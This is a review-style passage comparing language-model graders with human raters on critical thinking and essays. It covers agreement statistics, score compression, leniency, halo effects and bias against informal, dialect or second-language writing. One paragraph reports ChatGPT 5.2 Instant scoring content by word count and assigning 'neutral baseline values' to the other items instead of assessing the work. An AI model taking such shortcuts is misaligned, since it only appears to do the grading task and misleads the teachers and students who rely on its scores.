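Models usually agree best with human raters on things that are explicit in the text, such as an encouraging tone, a question about allergies or the presence of any inquiry. They do worse at judging whether a tutor recognised a mistake or a group resolved a problem. MASA seems to be an exception, because it scored broad dispositions and still came close to its experts' scores. This may be because people in its interviews repeatedly have to say what they would do and why, so a disposition that would stay hidden in an ordinary chat becomes an explicit statement like "I would look up the source". A model that does well on MASA's transcripts might do much worse on a normal tutoring session.

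The classroom researchers and Li and colleagues both got better results by splitting up the task than by asking one model for a score, but they differ on how much text to use. The classroom judges did best with five turns at a time, while MASA's scorer uses everything a person said about a disposition and checks it for consistency. Small models handle long transcripts badly, so the advantage of short excerpts may not apply to larger models. Worked examples helped with classroom turns and graduates' posts, but not with undergraduates' posts.

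The human raters varied between studies at least as much as the models did. MASA's experts agreed almost perfectly on the order of the participants, while Bonzi and colleagues' raters hardly agreed at all. Training doesn't always produce agreement. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) had three coders with backgrounds in education practise together for three rounds, then label about 285 messages from 50 conversations, with several labels allowed per message. Their average overlap, the number of shared labels divided by the number of labels any of them used, was 0.52. The study therefore has experts check human and model labels without knowing which are which, rather than treating human consensus as the correct answer. This approach would suit critical thinking well, because when a model and a human rater disagree about a student's argument, the human may have missed something.

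Except for GPT-5.2, the models in these studies are old. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the small Mistral and Vicuna models are far behind current ones, and DistilBERT is from an even earlier generation. Newer models would probably be better at recognising mistakes, since that depends partly on knowing the subject. GPT-5.2's result on cognitive presence is consistent with this, although its human coders also agreed with each other unusually well, which makes it easier for any judge to agree with them. But a stronger model can't make noisy human ratings more reliable, and it would still be judging from the same transcript as the experts who check it. Testing how well a model scores one person's critical thinking in an ordinary conversation requires a new comparison, with several trained raters and a current model.

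## Agreement with human raters on written arguments

Researchers have many more human scores for written arguments than for conversations. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) compares models with raters on 631 texts, while MASA's experts scored 70 people. An essay also has a single author, so a judge can't credit the student with a tutor's reasoning. It usually contains a claim, support and a conclusion, so raters can score subskills separately.

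Nobody asks the writer of an essay about a side she leaves out, and a reader can't see how she would respond to an objection. A language-model judge that agrees with human raters on essays may still do badly on chats, where people often spread an argument over several short replies. The opposite is also possible, because a good question can draw out reasoning that an essay leaves unstated.

### Six subskills in 500 school essays

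The most detailed evidence on separate subskills comes from Peczuh and colleagues, who applied their six-row rubric to 500 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Some of the original assignments gave students sources to read, and others probably asked only for the student's opinion. The public data didn't include the assignments or the sources, so neither the human coders nor the models saw them.

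Seven graduate students coded the essays. The first four practised on ten essays, discussed their disagreements and then coded ten more. On the second ten, their alpha ranged from 0.57 for relying on facts over opinions to 1.00 for synthesising sources. The team had set a minimum of 0.6, lower than the usual 0.8, and accepted the 0.57 because the coders mostly disagreed about statements they couldn't check without the missing sources. Three more coders then practised on essays that the first group had coded. After practice, everyone worked alone, so each of the 500 essays has only one person's labels. The alphas come from just ten essays, so a handful of labels can change them a lot.

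The rubric's lowest level, "Not Applicable", means that the essay doesn't contain the element at all, and it counts as 0 out of 4. A student whose assignment came with no sources would therefore probably get a 0 for synthesising them. Vantage instead excludes turns rated NA.

The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the rubric in a prompt, with or without scored examples. They also fine-tuned two much smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and ModernBERT, on 350 of the coded essays. On essays not used for training, agreement with the human codes (alpha) was 0.487 for GPT-5 without examples, 0.542 for GPT-5 with three examples of each level, 0.541 for ModernBERT and 0.606 for Llama.

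Llama had an advantage over GPT-5 because it was trained on hundreds of labels from the same coders and could learn how strict they were. When the team removed the descriptions of the rubric levels from its prompt, alpha fell only from 0.606 to 0.599. The descriptions mattered much more when the team trained Llama on some subskills and tested it on others. Alpha was then about 0.42 with the descriptions and near zero without them, and GPT-5 did better than Llama without any training. If a school adds a new row to its rubric, a model trained on the old rows may not score it reliably.

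All these overall alphas are inflated because they combine six subskills with different typical scores. Most essays cite no sources and get a 0 for synthesising them, while the most common label for avoiding fallacies is a 3. Based on the published label counts, a grader who gave every essay the most common label for each subskill, without reading it, would match 53% of the human labels and have an overall alpha of about 0.44.

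GPT-5 without examples matched 54% of the human scores and had an alpha of 0.487. Nobody had told it the typical levels, so it must have used some information from the essays, but its result is barely better than one could get without reading them. Llama's overall result is clearly better than GPT-5's, but its alpha was below 0.6 on five of the six subskills.

### High accuracy and low agreement on evidence strength

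The table shows how the models did on each subskill. The GPT-5 column comes from an earlier version of the study, which covered only the first 200 essays.

| Subskill | Coders' alpha (ten essays) | Essays at the commonest level | Llama, exact matches | Llama, alpha | GPT-5 with examples, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising sources | 1.00 | 57% | 78% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Evidence strength | 0.68 | 73% | 77% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
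| Counterarguments | 0.70 | 46% | 47% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Facts over opinions | 0.57 | 34% | 49% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 60% | 61% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Avoiding fallacies | 0.79 | 46% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Llama matched the coders on evidence strength 77% of the time, almost as often as on synthesising sources, but its alpha was only 0.23. Peczuh and colleagues attribute this to Llama always assigning "Emerging", the most common level. However, it must sometimes have assigned another level, because a constant answer would match about 73% of labels and give an alpha of zero or slightly less. GPT-5 had the same problem in the earlier version. It matched 81% of the labels, fewer than the 83% that answering "Emerging" every time would have matched.

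AI exactly matched human raters most often on synthesising sources and evaluating evidence strength, the two skills at which the education news site K-12 Dive reported that AI did best. Measured by alpha, however, agreement on evidence strength was the worst of the six.

A likely explanation for the low alpha is that the students rarely evaluated evidence. Only 16 of the 500 essays scored above "Emerging", the level at which an essay links evidence to a conclusion but doesn't evaluate how strong or relevant the evidence is. With so few examples, the study can't show whether a model would recognise a good evaluation of evidence. Noise in the human labels probably isn't the cause, since the first group of coders reached 0.68 on this subskill and the second group's labels agreed with the first's at a weighted kappa of 0.74.

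Llama's good result for synthesising sources, an alpha of 0.74, mostly shows that it can tell an essay that cites one source from an essay that cites none. In 91% of the essays, the student cited one source or none, so there was nothing to synthesise. A simple program that looked for quotation marks and titles might tell these essays apart nearly as well.

For fallacies, the coders had to judge whether an essay contained more evidence or more bad reasoning, and most of Llama's mistakes were off by one level. It marked down an essay on the Electoral College for complaints about fairness, although the student had also explained how the electoral votes work. It scored an essay on exploring Venus too high because the essay cited a lot of research, and it missed that the conclusion contradicted itself. The second error is more worrying for a critical thinking score, because a teacher would want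 the judge to notice a contradiction. The prompt may be part of the problem, since the coders had definitions of specific fallacies and the model didn't.

### Why the preprint named a different winner

Peczuh and colleagues released a first version of the study in October 2025. Its abstract reports that GPT-5 given examples performed best, with an alpha of 0.593. In the final version, from 2026, the fine-tuned Llama performed best.

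The first version compared GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and ModernBERT, but not Llama, on 200 essays, all coded by the first four graduate students. The team later added 300 essays coded by the three new coders. GPT-5's alpha then fell from 0.557 to 0.487 without examples and from 0.593 to 0.542 with them, even though it now got three examples of each level instead of one. ModernBERT's alpha rose from 0.491 to 0.541, presumably because it had more essays to learn from.

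The human labels changed as well. The first group of coders never used "Not Applicable" for evidence strength in its 200 essays, while the second group used it for 48 of its 300. The share of essays labelled as having no counterargument rose from 33% in the first batch to 55% in the second. The new essays may have been weaker or answered different assignments, but the new coders may also have used the lowest levels more readily. With one coder per essay, it is hard to tell which. If the coders did differ in this way, GPT-5's agreement with the human labels would fall more than that of a model trained on both groups' labels.

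The reversal shows that a model's agreement with people can drop by 0.05 or more when the essays and the coders change. It is poor evidence that small trained models are generally better than large prompted ones. GPT-5 is also well behind current models, which might do better with the same prompt.

### Counterarguments and a real word counter

In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues had 36 master's students in Sweden ask a language model to argue for a thesis, such as that humans are born with a capacity for language. Each student then wrote a counterargument of at least 300 words. The team dropped one counterargument after the student admitted that AI had written it. Two fellow students, the teacher and six language models scored each of the other 35 from 1 to 5 on focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references.

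The study measures agreement with the teacher using Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected statistic that is more reliable than kappa when most scores fall on one or two levels. AC2 was 0.33 for five of the models and 0.17 for the sixth, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The students agreed with the teacher far more closely, with an AC2 of 1.00 for the first set of peer reviews and 0.83 for the second. Adewumi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models' assessments generally align with human ones.

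These figures also seem to measure how closely each grader's class averages match the teacher's, rather than agreement on individual replies. All of them are multiples of one sixth, and the rubric has six items. If one rounds each grader's class average on each item to a whole number, the first student reviews match the teacher on all six items, the second on five, and five of the models on two, which gives exactly the reported values. (Llama's 0.17 fits too if its average of 4.486 for references counts as a 5.) An AC2 of 1.00 can't describe agreement on individual replies, because on one reply the student reviewer gave every item a 4 while the teacher gave four items a 5. A grader can match the teacher's class averages without knowing which replies are better.

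There was little difference between the replies to detect. The teacher's average was 4.3 on logic, the item closest to critical thinking, and the student reviewers' averages were almost the same. All three ChatGPT models averaged exactly 3 or exactly 4 on logic, for the whole class and for each of the two most popular topics, so each model almost certainly gave every student the same score.

One of these models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, attached a comment to its scores that helps explain this. According to the comment, it scored content by word count, scored references by looking for publication years or links, and gave the other items "neutral baseline values". This is close to how the hypothetical word counter described earlier works. The researchers had asked the ChatGPT models to score a zip file of the whole class's work and return a spreadsheet, which may have encouraged the shortcut. Sending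 the replies one at a time might have produced better scores.

The rubric would be a weak measure of critical thinking even with perfect agreement. Its criteria for style and references mainly concern academic writing, and the models' instructions defined sufficient content as at least 300 words. The only expert was also one of the study's authors. The study gives no good reason to think that these models scored counterarguments successfully, though it doesn't show that language models can't.

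### Students who had to evaluate evidence

Few of the students whose essays Peczuh and colleagues studied evaluated their evidence, perhaps because nobody had asked them to. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports on middle and high school students who had to write evaluations of scientific evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4o a rubric and examples that had already been scored, and used several readings of each text to settle on a score. Kappa between GPT-4o's scores and human scores ranged from 0.731 to 0.754 over three batches.

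Kappa then fell to −0.051 when the researchers removed the context from the prompts and stopped supervising the scoring. A value this close to zero suggests that the scores had almost no connection to the students' work, but the researchers made both changes at once, so it is hard to say which one mattered.

If the missing context lowered agreement, a school could fix this by always including the assignment and the evidence in the prompt. The effect of the supervision is harder to interpret. The researchers scored the first three batches interactively, and if they corrected the model during scoring, the 0.73 to 0.75 partly measures agreement between people. The model on its own could be much less accurate. A teacher who plans to let the model score a class's work overnight needs the figure for full context and no supervision, which lies somewhere between the two results.

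The researchers also found that the model saved labour, although typing up the students' work used some of the time it saved.

### Critical online reasoning

The German study by Baumartz and colleagues, from November 2026, has the most impressive agreement figures. University students searched the web and then wrote a short response to a practical problem. Economics and social science students considered questions such as where a start-up should relocate, while medicine and physics students worked on cases such as a toddler's ear infection. Two to five trained raters scored most of the 631 responses. The researchers tested 15 open models with many prompts.

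Replacing one human rater with a model, using the best combination of model and prompt, maintained or raised agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. The models also passed the "alternative annotator test" on 90 criteria. This test checks, for each human rater in turn, whether the model's scores fit the other raters' scores about as well as that rater's do, which is stricter than comparing the model with the whole group. All of the models can run on a university's own computers, which keeps student data private.

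But most of the criteria are yes-or-no checks of content. The models scored 95 criteria (the other eight are total scores). Of these, 68 belong to the medical tasks, and most of those are met if the student named something specific, such as the most likely diagnosis or a suitable treatment. The economics criteria include whether the response reaches a clear conclusion and whether it gives arguments on both sides. Only the criteria for coherence (0 to 3) and number of arguments (up to four) use a longer scale.

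Baumartz and colleagues also left out the two criteria about the sources students had consulted, because checking them would have required giving the models web access. The original test defines critical online reasoning to include judging whether a source is reliable. The models scored only the written reasoning that came afterwards, so the result of 91 out of 103 does not cover the judging of sources, which Pasquinelli and colleagues consider central to critical thinking.

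Two features of the comparison probably inflate the models' agreement with human raters. First, the main study tried about fifty combinations of model and prompt on each task, and picking the best of fifty will overstate agreement unless the researchers choose it on one set of responses and test it on another. Second, if a rater decides that a student didn't take the task seriously, every other criterion automatically gets the lowest score. This happened in about 6% of cases, and two raters who reject the same response then agree on all the other criteria. The results still support using a model as an extra rater for checklists like these, but Baumartz and colleagues say that schools need to keep validating the scores against human ratings.

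### A judge that saw only part of an improvement

A language model judging essays can miss most of an improvement that human raters see, as Vicuna did with the classroom discussions. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing tool that makes people set goals and break up the task before an AI drafts anything. In this Microsoft Research experiment, 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI's help, including one on whether a city should adopt a four-day week. About half had the tool for the first brief, and nobody had it for the second.

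GPT-5.4 scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including argument quality and the credibility of the evidence. The researchers put ten briefs with human scores in its prompt and averaged its scores over five readings of each brief. They then compared its scores with human scores on 107 other briefs, each rated by two people. The correlation was 0.662 and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.456.

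As with MASA, the gap between those two figures reflects a difference in harshness or in the range of scores used. The range matters for measuring improvement. On the 107 briefs, the human raters scored people who'd had the tool 0.44 points higher than those who hadn't on the first brief, and 0.43 higher on the second. The judge's scores for the two groups differed by only 0.07 each time, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

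If a narrower range explains the whole gap between the correlation and the ICC, the judge's scores were about 40% as spread out as the raters'. That would shrink a difference of 0.44 in the raters' scores to about 0.18 in the judge's. The judge's actual difference of 0.07 is lower still, although its margin of error includes 0.18. Across all 594 briefs, however, the judge's scores showed a small but reliable advantage for the tool. Kewenig and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge's scores didn't exaggerate the benefit. But a company that relied on the judge alone might have decided that the tool wasn't worth the extra time.

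The human raters and the judge also scored slightly different texts. Headings and other formatting had affected the judge's scores in a first round, so the researchers removed the formatting from the judge's copies but not from the human raters'. The human raters may have rewarded clear layout. Layout is unlikely to explain the largest difference, though, which was in feasibility. On both briefs, the human raters scored the tool's users about a point higher on feasibility, while the judge scored them almost no higher.

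These scores also describe the finished document, much of which an AI wrote. A strong argument in a brief may come from the author's careful thinking or from GPT-5.3, the model in the writing tool. A judge scoring a chat transcript could similarly credit a student with a tutor's reasoning, but can at least see who wrote what.

### Separating critical thinking from writing quality

Learning Commons' *Introduction* to its new scoring tools points out that a student can write fluent, well-organised prose that contains little reasoning. In September 2026, the organisation released a critical thinking evaluator for essays by students in grades 8 to 10. The evaluator uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its rubric draws on the same skills progression as Peczuh and colleagues' rubric and covers the same subskills, except for avoiding fallacies.

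The evaluator fixes some of the problems in the earlier study. The judge receives the assignment and up to five source passages along with the essay, so it can check whether a claim the student presents as fact comes from a source. It rates the synthesis of sources only if the student had more than one. It also returns an explanation and quotations from the essay with its ratings, so a teacher who doubts a rating for counterarguments can check whether the quoted sentence addresses the other side.

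A model may still be influenced by writing quality when told to ignore it. Students who write well also tend to state their reasons more clearly, and a model may find it easier to pick out good quotations from a polished essay. Learning Commons reports that cheaper models agreed with human raters less well, and less consistently, than the one it chose. That is a good reason to keep the chosen model, but fluent writing may have swayed the raters too, as with MASA. Testing the model on clumsy essays with good arguments and elegant essays with bad ones would better show whether it ignores writing quality.

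The overall score is the median of the ratings, so it can hide a serious gap. An essay with the top rating for evidence, facts and conclusions still gets the top overall score even if it contains no counterarguments and doesn't try to combine its sources. Learning Commons recommends the overall score for studying groups of essays, not for grading individual students, for whom the separate ratings are more useful.

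### The best- and worst-scored subskills

In Peczuh and colleagues' essays, GPT-5 and Llama both agreed with the coders most on synthesising sources and least on evidence strength. The order of the other criteria is unclear, because counterarguments came second for GPT-5 but second to last for Llama, whose alpha for them varied by about 0.15 between test sets. Both models agreed fairly well with the coders on relying on facts over opinions, but the first coders agreed with one another least on this criterion, so their scores are an unreliable standard for judging a model.

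As with conversations, models seem to do best when they check whether something appears in the text, such as a source, a diagnosis or an argument on each side. This fits earlier research that Baumartz and colleagues review. In one comparison of four models, agreement with human graders was higher on facts and definitions than on answers that needed inference. In another study, agreement fell as the scoring moved from yes-or-no criteria to finer scales.

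Agreement is worst for evaluating evidence, which is central to critical thinking. But the low alphas come from essays in which hardly any writers evaluated evidence. GPT-4o did much better with the science students, who had to evaluate evidence, although the model had human help. It is therefore too early to say that models can't score this subskill. In a fair test, students would assess a flawed piece of evidence, and several trained raters and a current model working without help would score every response.

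## Biases found when models grade students

A judge can agree fairly well with teachers overall and still treat some students unfairly. For example, if it marks down informal writing, students who write informally will lose marks on every assignment, and averaging scores from repeated runs won't correct this. Most studies of these biases use essays, and many look only at the overall mark, so they are indirect evidence about critical thinking scores. But a judge that uses a rubric to score a chat could make the same errors.

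### Marks for 761 psychology essays

For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a team led from Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. Each essay already had an official mark out of 100. The team tried 27 prompts per model and chose the best using about a fifth of the essays. It also combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The table compares these combined marks with the official marks.

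| University | Type of work | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

There are only five degree classes: first (70 and above), upper second, lower second, third and fail. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* says the researchers suspect that accuracy varied because Cambridge had the narrowest range of grades and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. A narrow range makes it easier to match the right class by chance, but it usually lowers weighted kappa. Cambridge had the highest kappa, so something else probably helped there too, such as more consistent human marking.

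When the team had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, 84% of GPT-5.4's marks were identical, as were 98% of Claude's and 99% of Gemini's. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human markers, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for each pair of models. They therefore share some errors, which combining their marks doesn't remove.

Newer models have since surpassed all three, but a stronger model isn't always a better grader. On Vals AI's *SAGE*, which tests how well models grade handwritten maths, Claude Fable 5 scored 51.9% in October 2026, below the much smaller Gemma 4 31B at 55.0%.

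### How an average can be right when the marks are wrong

OpRaise found central tendency in every model. On average, the models scored essays that human markers gave 75 several marks lower, and essays that human markers gave 50 several marks higher. The models and the markers agreed most closely in the upper 50s and low 60s, near the middle of each university's marks.

The average score can hide a model's tendency to pull students' scores toward a fixed point. In a hypothetical class of 100 students, for example, the model might give each student a score that is only 60% as far from 60 as the teacher's score, in the same direction.

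| Students | Teacher's mark | Judge's mark | Change of degree class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 45 | Fail to third |
| 10 | 45 | 51 | Third to lower second |
| 35 | 55 | 57 | None |
| 35 | 65 | 63 | None |
| 10 | 75 | 69 | First to upper second |
| 5 | 85 | 75 | None |

The teacher's marks and the judge's both average 60, their correlation is 1, and they typically differ by only 3.6 marks. But the judge passes all five students the teacher failed, and gives firsts to only five of the fifteen students who got them from the teacher. A teacher who used the judge to find students who needed help with their reasoning would miss the ones who needed it most.

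One way to detect central tendency is to compare the spread of the model's marks with that of the human marks. OpRaise reports this as a compression score, where 1 means the spreads are equal. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

Even a judge that gave every essay its true mark would have a compression score below 1, because random error spreads out the human marks. An essay's mark of 75, for example, was probably raised by luck, and a second human marker would on average give it less. This perfect judge's compression score would be the square root of the human marks' reliability. At Cambridge, the models' combined marks had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, so by the ceiling formula the human marks' reliability was at least 0.65², or about 0.42. A perfect judge's compression score there would therefore be at least 0.65. Noise in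 the human marks could explain Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham, but it can't easily explain Gemini's 0.47.

Central tendency is common among model judges but not universal. Sunkavalli used two human raters to test for it more reliably, sorting American school essays by one trained rater's scores and then comparing the judges with the other rater, whose errors had not affected the sorting. On two of the four essay sets, all eleven judges were still more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. The effect disappeared on a third set and reversed on the fourth, which contained long stories.

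The wording of rubrics may contribute to models' tendency to score near the middle. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* that models struggle when the top levels differ only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers have learned to tell apart. Uncertainty could also contribute, because a grader that can't tell how good an essay is minimizes its average error by guessing near the middle.

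Prompting hasn't fixed the compression yet. Some of OpRaise's 27 prompts gave the model the expected distribution of marks and told it to avoid bunching them, but even the best prompts left the marks compressed. Stretching the marks afterwards would work perfectly in the invented class because the judge ranks every student correctly. With real correlations of 0.36 to 0.65, stretching also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Google's Vantage uses a regression fitted to human scores to convert labels for each turn into a conversation score. This kind of regression can make compression worse because it reduces the average error by predicting scores closer to the middle.

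### When models are generous

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (August 2026) reported what looks like a different bias. It covered the study by Kay and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The human marks averaged 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher, depending on the model and the prompt.

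The set-up affected the marks more than the choice of model did. When the prompt contained only the rubric and an essay, GPT-4o's average was about the same as the human average, and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 marks lower. When Kay and colleagues gave the models one essay after another in the same chat, both averages were about seven marks above the human one, and the marks varied less than in any other set-up. When they supplied human marks as a guide, with or without written feedback, the averages were roughly two to five marks too high. The researchers can't explain the rise in the long chats, but starting a new chat for each student is an easy precaution.

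The models hardly distinguished weak essays from strong ones. The predicted differences imply that they would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. The study's design probably exaggerates this, because only one academic marked each essay and the team used that same mark to pick essays from across the range, so some of the very high and very low marks were partly luck. The 40-mark gap in the news story was for a single criterion, organisation. The largest gap in an overall mark was 24.

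Compression alone can make a judge look generous or harsh. In the invented class, the weaker half of the students average 51 from the teacher and 54.6 from the judge, while the stronger half average 69 and 65.4. A researcher who tested only the weaker half would conclude that the judge was generous. But compression can't explain the seven extra marks in the long chats. The bioscience essays averaged 66, above the level where OpRaise's models began to mark lower than people, so compression alone should have lowered their average. ChatGPT's marks for those essays were both generous and compressed.

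Other judges are harsh. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges marked the Brazilian essays lower than the human reference. On the American essays, all eleven judges still available were harsher than the trained raters, by 1% to 42% of the scale, while the two raters' averages differed by at most 1%. Even one study can find leniency on one criterion and harshness on another. Kay and colleagues' largest differences were 16 marks too many for content and eight too few for presentation. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models often scored grammar and conventions more harshly than people did.

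A constant error is the easiest kind to fix. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average error, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. This lowered the typical error from 191 points out of 1,000 to 160, and adjusting the spread of the scores as well lowered it to 154. The correction matters most near a pass mark. Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600 before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones.

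### Lenient reviews of critical thinking questions

Models can also be generous when they review a test before any student takes it. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, Kim, Khalil and Shin had one human expert and four OpenAI models review 18 multiple-choice questions for pupils aged about 12 to 14. An AI had written the questions to test six parts of critical thinking, such as analysis and evaluation. The reviewers rated each question and its parts as "dissatisfied", "neutral" or "satisfied".

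On several components, the expert gave the lowest rating to two of the 18 questions (11%). The models almost never gave that rating. One model, o3-mini, gave the answer choices the same rating in all 18 questions.

The expert also noticed faults that the models missed, including answers that appeared word for word in the passage. Pupils can get such questions right by matching words, so they measure reading more than critical thinking. A school that relied on the models' reviews could end up with an invalid test even if it scored every answer correctly.

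This is limited evidence of leniency, because the expert may have been unusually strict and all four models are now old. Kim and colleagues also gave the models the expert's guidelines without trying other prompts. Asking the models for the most serious fault in each question might have produced more criticism. Adding questions with known faults would show how many of those faults a reviewer misses, without relying on one person's standards.

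### Length, vocabulary and informal language

OpRaise also measured each essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and how it connected ideas. All four predicted the models' marks, with small effects, but barely predicted the human marks, so on these essays the models weren't just copying a human preference. Range of vocabulary had the strongest effect, mostly because of Gemini and Claude.

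These are correlations, so they don't prove that longer words or extra paragraphs raise a score. Answers with connecting words such as "therefore" may also be better reasoned. Stronger evidence comes from changing the style of an answer while trying to keep its content the same.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects grades, using their own answers to 20 essay questions, 20 maths problems and 20 programming tasks. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models then graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

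| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Style made little difference in maths and programming, where the model can check the answer, and only one of the twelve comparisons in these subjects showed a statistically significant penalty. An argument about a social question has no answer to check, so the model may rely more on how the argument sounds. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models associate informal language with poor content because they learned mostly from formal text. Both problems affect the scoring of critical thinking in chats, because students type informally and the quality of an argument is hard to verify.

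No human raters graded the rewritten versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have taken off as many points. Casual rewriting can also change an argument. Turning "this would probably reduce traffic" into "this would totally fix traffic" makes the language less formal and the claim less careful, and a good judge should detect the change in the claim. The experiment used 20 essays and two older models, so the exact sizes of the penalties may differ for current judges.

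Telling the models to ignore style was not enough to prevent bias here. Choosing another model may help more, since Qwen's penalties were a third to a half smaller than Llama's and, in OpRaise, GPT-5.4 depended less on vocabulary than the other two models.

### Halo across rubric rows

A language model may lower a student's score for evidence because her grammar is poor. This is a halo effect, in which one judgment affects several rows of the rubric. It can make detailed scores useless for teaching. A student who finds good evidence but never considers an opposing view should get a high score on one row and a low score on another. If the model bases both scores on its overall judgment of her work, her teacher can't tell from them which skill she needs to practice.

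Students who are good at one kind of reasoning are often good at others, so correlated scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's harshness and each criterion's difficulty. The remaining differences in scores would correlate across criteria if a judge that scored an essay higher than expected on one criterion also tended to do so on the others.

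When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same American essays as trained human raters, on the same criteria, this remaining correlation was lower for the judges than for the raters, which suggested that the judges had less halo. In the planned comparison, the correlation had been higher for the judges, averaging 0.26 against 0.15 for the raters, but the judges had scored Brazilian essays and the raters American ones, with different criteria.

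| Essay set | Typical judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures changed a lot between the two analyses even though the raters' scores were the same, so the method's results depend on which graders it includes. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. There is no good evidence yet that models show more halo than trained people, but some models show enough to obscure a student's strengths and weaknesses.

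Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo of the cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16, and reduced it for five of the six. Some of that drop may come from noise, because scores in a single response can share the same random error. Separate requests give each score its own error, which lowers the correlation between scores without making any of them more accurate. Separate requests are still worth trying when a teacher needs a score for each criterion, but someone should check those scores against human scores on the same criteria.

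### Second-language writers

A language model can often identify second-language writers from their writing, so it can score them differently even when it isn't told their first language. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o predicted from essays whether English was the writer's first language. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly.

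This could mean that recognising a non-native writer changes the score. But the most recognisable essays probably also have the most unusual phrasing, which could affect the score by itself. Jadhav and colleagues found penalties for non-native phrasing in their experiment, which makes that explanation plausible. Either way, removing names and language backgrounds from the prompt won't solve the problem.

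Comparing a model judge's scores with human scores may not fully reveal a bias against certain phrasing, since the human raters may mark down the same phrasing. Finding the bias requires having both people and the judge score two differently worded versions of the same argument.

### Dialect

The clearest null result comes from a study of dialect in maths answers. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 real answers containing a feature of African American English, such as "they is" or "I done it this way", and made a copy of each with that feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average (95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher), so any average penalty for a single feature was probably small.

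The study changed only one feature per answer, and many copies still contained other non-standard grammar or spelling, so its results can't rule out a penalty for writing an entire answer in dialect. At least one edit also changed the mathematics. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", meaning that 12 dollars was the most anyone could pay, but in the standard version anyone could pay more than 12 dollars.

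Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-4o not to penalise dialect. Scores rose by 0.34 for the original answers but also by 0.26 for the standard versions, so most of the increase had little to do with the feature being tested. The new prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for the top level of the rubric, which could raise any student's score. A fair test of the instruction would leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

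People may be more biased than models when grading essays. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which human graders took more marks off for African American English grammar than for bad writing. GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than the human graders' scores, though it often misidentified parts of speech in its feedback.

Training could introduce some dialect bias. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English, and often preferred the mainstream version. This bias could plausibly carry over to grading, but they did not test models that grade students.

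### Race, gender and school

A description of the student can directly affect the score a model gives. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews an experiment in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student. The scores changed with the student's race, social class and type of school, and with the order of the prompts in the chat. The model is several generations old, so the experiment shows that this bias can occur but doesn't measure how large it is in current models.

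*Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models reviewing research papers gave higher ratings to authors from high-status institutions and to senior researchers, while the effects of gender were less consistent. A well-known school's name might help a student in the same way, and the simplest precaution is to leave it out of the prompt.

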